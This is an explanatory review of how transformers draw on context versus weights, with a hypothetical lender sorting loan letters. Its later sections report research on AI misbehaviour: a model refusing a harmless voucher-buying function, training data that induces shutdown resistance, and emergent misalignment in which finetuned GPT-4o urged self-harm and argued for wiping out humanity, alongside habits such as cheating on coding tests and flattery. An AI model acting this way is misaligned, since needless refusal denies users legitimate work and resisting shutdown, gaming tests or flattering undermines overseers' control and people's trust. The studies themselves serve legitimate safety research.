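In the relabelling test, learners who trained on varied pictures answered from the ring, while those who trained on heavily repeated ones answered from memory. Both people and transformers switched between the two near α = 1, although people changed more gradually. By the end of training, all the human groups were about equally good at the training task, so training accuracy would not have revealed the difference. A replication with 120 new participants gave the same results.

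The 97.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because with α = 4 one picture filled 139 of the 150 training trials, and the memory test drew pictures in the same proportions. Someone who always pressed that picture's digit would have scored about 93%, and had little reason to look for a rule. With α = 0, each picture appeared only once, so people had little chance to memorise anything. The comparison with α = 2 is fairer, because the most common picture filled only 61% of the trials. In a later experiment, people who trained on that distribution were also better at the memory test and worse with new pictures than people who trained on varied ones.

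### Learning both strategies

Few transformers or people learned both strategies from a Zipf distribution. Of the transformers, 26.7% relied only on the context and 66.7% only on their weights. The rest did better than chance on both tests but used the context poorly. Only 4% of people did well on both tests.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then mixed the two kinds of training. In shuffled order, half the trials used equally likely pictures and half used a skewed distribution with α = 2. This time 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. People averaged 65.6% with new pictures and 57.4% from memory.

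Another experiment kept the same mixture but put the varied and repetitive trials in separate blocks. People who saw the varied trials first did better with new pictures than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and both groups remembered familiar pictures equally well. The evidence for the advantage with new pictures is moderate (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper's methods section lists the two orders the other way round, but this is probably a mistake, since the results, figure and discussion all agree with each other.

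The transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned one strategy in the first half of training and lost it in the second. They trained on far more examples than people did, so they had more opportunity to forget. But their scores during training don't show a stage at which they were good at both, so longer training is probably not the only reason they differed from people.

### Two uses of "rule"

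Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield associate the context with a rule and the weights with memory, whereas the 2022 finding linked rules to the weights. Both descriptions are right, because "rule" means something different in each.

In the ring task, the rule is to find the copy, move three steps and read the digit. This procedure counts as a rule because it works for pictures the learner has never seen. A transformer learns the procedure in training and stores it in its weights, since it is the same on every trial. The context supplies only the pictures and digits for each trial. In the 2022 study, by contrast, a rule is a way of classifying items that uses as few features as possible.

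A learner can follow the procedure and still be exemplar-based in the 2022 sense. If the ring held the purple and green shapes from the partial exposure test, labelled with digits, and the green circle was in the middle, there would be no exact copy to find. A learner who knew to move three steps would still have to decide where to start, because the green circle is equally similar to two shapes with different digits. The transformers in this study solved the task with an induction circuit, which tends to match by overall similarity.

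People seem to have used a similar procedure. In one experiment, participants saw a blurred ring and had to move a small clear window over it with the mouse. Those trained on varied pictures found the copy on 84.5% of trials with new pictures and the right digit on 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for those trained on repetitive pictures. However, the transformer links every picture in the ring to its digit at once, while people link only the one they are looking for.

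The memory test also does not show how many features a learner uses. Someone could remember a whole photograph or only the patch of colour that distinguishes it from the others. Telling these apart would require something like the partial exposure test, which Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield did not run. Their results are therefore compatible with the 2022 finding. A single network could apply a learned procedure to new items in its prompt, match those items by overall similarity, and rely on only a few features when it answers from its weights.

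### How training data affect the balance

Chan and colleagues found in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the training data influence which source a transformer uses. Their 12-layer networks received eight labelled characters and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the answer could come from either the weights or the context.

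In-context learning was stronger when more of the sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's character also appeared three times in the context. It also grew stronger as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, and when each character had several possible labels. More variation between drawings of the same character strengthened it too. Such variation makes the task harder, but it hampered learning in the weights more than learning from the context.

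Chan and colleagues reported a "sweet spot" at a Zipf exponent of 1, where a model could do well using either the context or its weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield dispute this. In their experiments at that exponent, some networks used the context and others used their weights, but averaging the results hid this split. They found the same split in networks of up to ten layers. Their tasks differed from Chan and colleagues', so the results don't prove that the 2022 networks were split in the same way.

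Some of the 2022 networks also first used the context and later shifted towards their weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues followed this up in 2023 and found that in-context learning can emerge and then fade if training continues long enough. A test that shows a network following its context therefore describes the network at one point in training, and the result may change with further training.

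### Competition and cooperation between strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a smaller network to find out why this happens. The network had two attention layers. It saw two labelled characters, then had to label another drawing of one of them. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character had a fixed label in training. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the network followed the swapped labels early in training, but later gave the fixed labels it had learned.

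However, the network still relied on the context as well as its weights. When the correct label was missing from the context, it did barely better than chance. When the correct label was present but next to the wrong character, it chose that label 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the context. It was using its weights to recognise which label in the context belonged to the query. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

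The transformers in the ring task depended less on the context. In their memory test, the seven digits in the context were random, so the context lacked the correct digit in almost half of the trials (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The transformers trained on repetitive data still scored near 100%.

Singh and colleagues found that the second layer of their network hardly changed during the switch and kept finding and copying a label. The first layer's heads began as the previous-token heads of an induction circuit but later attended to the label itself, so the second layer could match the query to a label regardless of the character next to the label.

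The two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. Sharing can help the in-context strategy emerge. When the labels changed in every sequence, so the answer could be found only in the context, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy. They call this combination of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

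Putting exactly the same drawing in the context and the query made in-context learning last. Normally the network has to match two different drawings of a character, which may be harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. Identical drawings remove that disadvantage. This also worked in a 12-layer transformer, although in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison version.

### Learning speed and capacity

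In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain whether a network memorises labels or uses the context by how quickly it learns each strategy. Their network had one attention layer followed by a feedforward part, which processes the result without looking at other tokens. The context contained 100 items from a fixed set of K, each with one of two labels, and the query repeated one of the items. Networks memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and used the context when K was well above it. Near the threshold, the random starting weights determined which strategy a network learned.

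Running out of room to memorise can't explain this threshold, because the feedforward part could memorise sets of up to 50,000 items. Nguyen and Reddy's explanation uses a simplified network that adds a score from each source:

P(label 1) = σ(score from weights + score from context),

where σ converts the total into a probability. Training strengthens the context score at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of items in the context and c measures how much error remains when the network answers from its weights. If the network finishes memorising first, c falls to zero and there is nothing left to drive learning from the context.

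The time needed to learn the in-context strategy grows in proportion to the context length N, while the time needed to memorise K items grows roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two equal gives a threshold K proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The experiments gave a very similar exponent, 1.41. Doubling the context length would therefore multiply the threshold number of items by about 2.7.

The same model accounts for fading. A network that has learned to use the context keeps memorising, but very slowly. As it memorises more, the context score contributes less to accuracy, and a penalty on large weights gradually removes that score. In these experiments, fading occurred only when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the feedforward part.

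Nguyen and Reddy treat the two strategies as largely independent, whereas Singh and colleagues found that they share a layer. Differences in architecture may explain the disagreement. A feedforward part can memorise labels without help from attention, but Singh and colleagues' main network had none, so it had to store its labels in the attention layers.

Musat and colleagues reach a related result mathematically for a two-layer network that predicts the partner of a word, such as "Turing" after "Alan". The network learns the usual partners first, because this requires only one kind of change to the weights, while an induction circuit requires three. After that, the training signal for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

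r + (1 − r)v

of its original strength, where r is the share of rare words, which the network can't memorise, and v is how often a common word has an unusual partner. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. Repeating the relevant pair in a long context strengthens the signal in proportion to the number of repetitions, which helps to explain why bursty data favour in-context learning. The proof assumes a simplified network in which some parts of the attention layers stay fixed.

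In-weights learning comes first in this account, but Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning come first. The two results are consistent if the faster strategy appears first, because Singh and colleagues' network needed a long time to store labels for 12,800 kinds of character.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that capacity also matters. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each chain had ten states, and they varied the number of chains in the training data.

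The networks memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94, and developed an induction circuit, which also works for a new chain, when there were more. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, they eventually switched from the induction circuit to memorising. Above 7,000 they should go on generalising indefinitely, because they can't store the chains reliably. The 7,000 figure was extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer chains, and another method gave about 5,000.

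Two interventions support the idea that learning speed determines the lower threshold. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.

Memorising in this task still requires the context. The network averages information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, then retrieves that chain's probabilities from its weights. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from another chain, the network made predictions for that chain instead. As in the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found, the context selects from what the weights have stored, so an answer can depend on both sources even when they don't conflict.

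### Evidence from large language models

None of these studies trained a language model on ordinary text, but the relabelling test is easy to run on such models because it needs only a prompt. When researchers reversed the labels of film reviews in 2023, larger language models followed the prompt more than smaller ones did, and finetuning changed the balance further. Whether the weights or the context wins therefore depends on the model's size and finetuning.

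Text has many of the properties that favour in-context learning in small transformers. Most words are rare and tend to appear in clusters, and the same word can mean different things in different documents. Chan and colleagues also point out that word frequencies in many languages follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1. Language models clearly use both their weights and their prompts, but the idea that these properties are the reason is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require training large models on text with altered statistics.

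Some of the mechanisms also have counterparts in large models, where researchers have found induction heads and internal vectors that represent the task in a prompt. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the circuit that produces and uses those vectors in a large language model.

The fading of in-context learning has been shown only in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. It may not happen in the same way in language models, whose training text contains far more than they can memorise. Nguyen and Reddy caution that large models may contain many more interacting parts, and that natural tasks often lack a clear line between memorising and generalising. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield add that scale and pretraining could affect which strategy a model uses.

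The balance between weights and context could also vary within one model, depending on how familiar an item is. In the ring task, both people and transformers remembered frequent items better than rare ones. A language model might similarly follow its prompt about an obscure name but rely on its weights for a famous one, so a relabelling test with invented words may not predict what it does with familiar words. Hybrid strategies also complicate the 2022 distinction. None of these studies gave the partial exposure test to a network that uses its weights to choose among labels in its context, so it is unknown whether such a network would generalise by rules or by similarity to examples.

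## What the distinction predicts about unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a lender wants a language model to sort letters from loan applicants. If the model has followed rules in a partial exposure test with coloured shapes, the lender might expect it to apply the right rule to an unusual letter. For that expectation to be justified, the test must measure a stable tendency that carries over from shapes to letters. The lender must also know whether the answer will come from the weights or the prompt, and which features of a letter the model represents.

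### The weakest premise

The evidence for a stable tendency is mixed. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment with faces, exemplar bias varied widely between pairs of attributes, and Chan and colleagues' small transformers gave different answers after different training. A score for exemplar bias therefore describes a model with a particular course of training, tested on a particular pair of features.

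No one seems to have tested whether a model's score on coloured shapes predicts its score on real documents. The lender can avoid assuming that it does by running the test on letters. It can also give familiar letters new labels in the prompt to see whether the model follows the knowledge in its weights or the examples in the prompt, although a model may use both at once.

The premise about features is the weakest, because the lender can only test features that someone has thought of. "The fewest features" and "overall similarity" are also undefined without a list of features. A model might represent a van, an invoice book and an irregular income separately, or it might have a single feature for letters from tradespeople. If it has the single feature, a rule about tradespeople uses as few features as a rule about missed repayments. Dasgupta and colleagues knew the features when they built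 rule-like and exemplar-like models for points on a plane. They note that this is difficult in most applications, where a network learns its own features.

Accidental features can affect even leading models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for inappropriate responses. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a harmless function for buying vouchers and warned the user about unauthorised access to financial data. The researchers think words such as "invoice" and "voucher" triggered the refusal. Rewording prompts that had caused such failures, without changing their substance, reduced the failure rate only slightly. Because the program looks for failures, its results don't show how common they are. They also don't show whether a model has learned a bad rule about financial words or is comparing the request with ones it learned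 to refuse.

Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. Each contains about 150 ordinary-looking examples, and the side effects cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In trials on 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect 63% of the time and a leading language model scored 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The searches favoured surprising datasets, so the effects of an ordinary set of loan letters are probably easier to predict.

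### Two learners read the same letters

Suppose a missed repayment is a good reason to refuse a loan, while owning a van is irrelevant. The lender's past letters happen to include only three of the four combinations:

| Past letter | Decision |
|---|---|
| No missed repayment, no van | Approve |
| No missed repayment, van | Approve |
| Missed repayment, no van | Refuse |

Suppose a new loan applicant's letter mentions a missed repayment and a van. Repayment history alone explains every past decision, so a rule-based learner refuses the loan. An exemplar-based learner compares the letter with earlier ones, and it matches the refused letters on repayment and some of the approved letters on the van. These matches support both decisions about equally, so the learner may approve a risky loan because the letter resembles those of reliable tradespeople.

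The rule learner's advantage depends on the data. If all the refused letters and none of the approved ones had also come from one town, a rule about the town would be just as sparse. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that rule-based generalisation finds the features that cause the outcome only if the true explanation is also the simplest.

Exceptions are a different problem, because both kinds of learner can get them wrong. Suppose an applicant missed a repayment because her bank froze her account by mistake, and the lender would want to approve her loan. If no past letter describes such a case, a rule learner will refuse her, and an exemplar learner probably will too, because her letter mostly resembles the refused ones.

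The two learners can differ when the past letters include a few approved exceptions. To fit every label, a rule would have to include the bank's mistake as a second feature. But training often produces a simpler solution that gets a few labels wrong, and a learner with such a solution will keep refusing these applicants. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that rule-based systems can over-apply their rules in this way when data contain many rare cases.

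An exemplar learner handles exceptions well only if they are distinctive. As an illustration, take the generalised context model with s = 0.2, so that each mismatch removes four-fifths of the similarity. There is one approved exception and there are 50 ordinary refusals, and the calculation leaves out all other approvals. If the new letter matches the exception exactly and differs from every refused letter on m features, then

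probability of approval = 1 / (1 + 50 × 0.2^m).

This is 9% if the letter differs from the refusals on one feature, 33% if it differs on two and 71% if it differs on three. The explanation about the frozen account is therefore not enough by itself. The letter also has to differ from ordinary refusals in other ways, some of which may be irrelevant.

If Chan and colleagues' results for small transformers carried over to letters, the predictions would be:

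| New letter | Past letters trained into the weights | Past letters in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed repayment and van | Refuse | Undecided |
| Bank's mistake, with no similar past letter | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Bank's mistake, with a few similar past letters | Refuse if training tolerates a few errors, otherwise approve | Approve if the letter is much closer to the exceptions than to the refusals |

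A large language model will probably refuse the applicant with the van more often than the last column suggests, because larger models followed rules in the prompt more. The 2022 study makes no prediction for finetuned language models.

The closest published case to the letters is probably Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment with film reviews. An accidental link between the word "film" and one label misled a network that had learned the task in its weights. The network was small and recurrent, not a transformer, but the lender still shouldn't assume that finetuning will stop a model from relying on the van.

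### More examples help, but less on unfamiliar inputs

A much larger study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), tests the prompt side of these predictions, though not with letters. De Wynter gave nine artificial tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. The tasks included checking whether a string contained "abcabb", whether a binary string had an even number of zeros, and whether a series of moves led through a maze.

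Each prompt contained up to 100 examples. One test set came from the same distribution as the examples, and four came from distributions progressively further away. These distributions differed in a property specific to the task, such as the size of a maze. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

As the number of examples grew, the gap between the models narrowed and accuracy rose, usually peaking at 50 to 100 examples. The best average across the models was 94% for finding "abcabb" but only 63% for checking a complete route through a maze. A simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve either task, so their formal similarity was a poor guide to performance. Accuracy isn't the same as inductive bias, but the difference between the two tasks is a reason to doubt that results from coloured shapes will carry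 over to letters.

Accuracy also fell as the test inputs moved further from the examples. The decline was steepest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, with an average slope of −1.4, compared with −0.4 for examples alone. If these slopes measure percentage points per test set, as seems likely, accuracy with chain of thought fell by about six points across the whole range. The slope varied by model, from −0.6 for GPT-4 Turbo to −2.7 for GPT-4o.

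To find out what the models relied on, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy was low with few examples but came close to that of normal prompts as the number of examples grew. The examples had evidently become more important than the instructions. Changing the order of the examples made little difference, but accuracy fell when each question came with a new random set of examples.

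It is harder to explain why GPT-4o did at least as well on average when all its examples had the negative label. Such examples can't show a rule learner which feature separates the labels, and they give an exemplar learner no positive examples to match. The model must have based its answers on something else, perhaps the instructions or what it had learned in training. So even when a prompt is full of examples, they may not determine the answer.

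The study concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning that relies too much on accidental regularities in the prompt. This agrees with the prediction that an exemplar learner will struggle on unfamiliar inputs. But the study never changes one irrelevant feature while keeping everything else the same, so accuracy could also have fallen because the inputs got harder or because the models had found a wrong rule. Counting zeros depends on every digit, so a preference for few features wouldn't help with that task.

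Simpler methods, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction, beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them. But the simpler methods had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better and still be fragile.

### When a bad habit spreads

Finetuning can change a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the training data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The term doesn't cover a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it, or a model whose answers have become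 incoherent.

The reported rates are hard to compare. Most studies ask a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and use another language model to score the answers. The rate changes with the questions, the scoring model and the threshold for a bad answer. Domingues and colleagues finetuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that some models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in very different ways.

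Rule-based generalisation could explain why the habit spreads. If every training example is bad, "behave badly" fits the data and uses no feature of the question, while "behave badly when writing code" uses one. A learner that prefers the fewest features would choose the broader habit. Adding harmless conversations to the training data would rule out the broader habit and make the narrower one the simplest explanation. None of the studies below included the partial exposure test, so this is an interpretation of their results.

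In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When the prompt did not refer to code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were bad, even with 90% insecure code in the training data. When the system prompt asked for answers in a Python template, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave bad answers 22.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with a rate of 31.2% under that prompt.

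Harmless data therefore confined the habit to prompts that resembled the bad data. But the bad training examples were programming tasks in a code format, and the harmless ones were ordinary questions in an ordinary format. The test put an ordinary question in a code format, which makes it a cue-conflict test. The 22.3% measures how often the format outweighed the topic, not whether the model generalised by rules.

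In another experiment, the researchers trained models on poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for everything else. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave bad answers to three selected sea-themed questions 1.4% to 8.7% of the time, and never to the ordinary versions. "I feel bored on a fishing trip" led to bad answers 8.7% of the time, while the same complaint about a road trip led to none.

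This corresponds to the zero-shot condition, in which both kinds of learner should base their behaviour on whether fish are mentioned. The model had seen that fish separated poisonous recipes from safe ones, but its training data contained only recipes. Adding harmless conversations that didn't mention fish would make this a partial exposure test. A rule learner would still misbehave on the fishing trip, while an exemplar learner would not clearly favour either behaviour, because the question also resembled the harmless conversations. The low rates of misbehaviour already suggest that the model had not learned a strict rule about fish.

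### How far the habit reaches

Other results look more like generalisation by similarity to the training examples, even though the information is in the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) finetuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They gave the models 822 prompts and used the model's internal vectors from before finetuning to measure how far each prompt was from the training data.

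Answers became less harmful as this distance increased. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before finetuning. The figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. They found the pattern across many layers, though. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the spread was uneven and that a model's activations before finetuning could predict its answers afterwards.

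The form of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code while keeping its meaning, and did the reverse with insecure code. The code versions led to less misalignment than the advice versions, by an average of 52.5%. A learner that used only the harmful content should have been much less affected by the change in format.

It is possible to predict the spread of a habit without classifying the learner. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. They then compared the rate of the habit on the training topic with its rate on other topics. The two rates approximately followed

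Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly the habit on a new topic grows with the habit on the training topic.

In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a habit that appears in 50% of answers on the training topic appears in about 31% on the new topic. If training raises the rate on the training topic to 97.7%, the rate on the new topic rises to 69%. With β = 0.25, the rate on the new topic would reach only 50%.

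For each pair of topics, one line fitted all five models well. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in the 14 main comparisons. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Common regularisation methods, such as weight decay, hardly changed the slope.

Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a slope of 0.37 from medical questions to do-it-yourself questions when they trained only those layers, and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Flattery spread almost completely to new topics in both cases. How far a habit learned in the weights spreads therefore depends on the habit and on which weights change.

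How far a finetuned habit spreads to other prompts also depends on the prompt used during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) finetuned 120 versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They taught four habits, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of a habit under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

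A habit learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while one learned under an unusual prompt could stay mostly within that prompt. Habits tended to be narrower when the prompt moved the model's internal vectors further from their usual state (correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). After Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt much as it did with no prompt, habits it learned under that prompt spread further. The narrowness of flattery, for example, fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6. This intervention shows more strongly than the correlations that the training prompt affects how far a habit spreads.

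### Whether examples in the prompt spread less

These results might suggest that habits spread broadly from the weights and stay narrow in the context. The evidence doesn't establish this. Li and colleagues compared finetuning with two kinds of prompt on four models, using a broader set of user questions than in their main test:

| Source of the behaviour | Average correlation between distance and harmfulness | Average harmfulness, from 0 to 100 |
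|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | −0.745 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to act evil | −0.082 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.429 | 17.5 |

They conclude that finetuning on insecure code does not simply give a model a general evil character. However, the eight examples were openly evil answers to broad questions, so the comparison doesn't show what narrow examples in a prompt would do. The distances also appear to be measured from the insecure code in all three cases. An exemplar learner with those eight examples should misbehave most on questions like the ones in its prompt, which may be far from code. The positive correlation could therefore reflect similarity-based generalisation. Measuring distance from the eight examples would test this.

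However, *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Li and colleagues, reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment.

A fair comparison of finetuning and prompting would use the same narrow examples and the same unrelated test questions for both. The habit would also need to appear equally often on the original topic. In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, a habit that is weaker on that topic usually spreads less, so a short prompt could look safer only because the model has learned less from it.

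How widely a model applies a habit to unfamiliar inputs is not enough to show whether it learned a rule or generalises from exemplars. An exemplar learner can spread a habit widely if distant examples still affect its answers, and a habit can stay narrow in a rule learner if the rule applies only to a particular topic.

### Testing a model on its own task

The lender can choose between finetuning and prompting without settling any of this, by running the partial exposure test on its own letters with each method.

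The first step is to list the features that ought to matter and those that might matter by accident, such as a van, a town, the length of a letter or a standard closing phrase. A language model may help with the list, since one did well in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Editors can then write four versions of each letter, with and without the missed repayment and with and without the van, keeping everything else the same.

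For partial exposure, the lender leaves out letters with both a missed repayment and a van. For the cue-conflict control, it also leaves out letters with neither. Both sets should have the same number of letters, with approvals and refusals equally common. The lender puts each set in a prompt and finetunes a separate copy of the model on it. It then tests every version on new letters with both a missed repayment and a van, and subtracts the share of refusals in the control from the share after partial exposure.

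The model should also label new letters of the familiar kinds, to show that it has learned the task. Repeating the test with the labels swapped would show whether the model simply prefers one answer. A separate set of letters about bank mistakes would show how well each method handles exceptions.

Small tests can mislead. With 200 test letters in each condition and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on rule-basedness is about

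1.96 × √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.10.

The margin of error on the difference between finetuning and prompting is about 0.14. Finetuning also varies from run to run, so the lender should train several copies of the model.

If the van affects the decisions, adding real letters with the missing combination is probably better than removing approved letters that mention a van. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments, filling in the missing combination produced more rule-based answers than removing neighbouring examples, even when both changes reduced the accidental correlation. This is unsurprising, since the added examples show the network the right answer for that combination.

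If the lender chooses finetuning, it should also check for side effects on unrelated questions. Some of these questions should look like loan letters, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model that gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions could give many more when the prompt resembled its training data.
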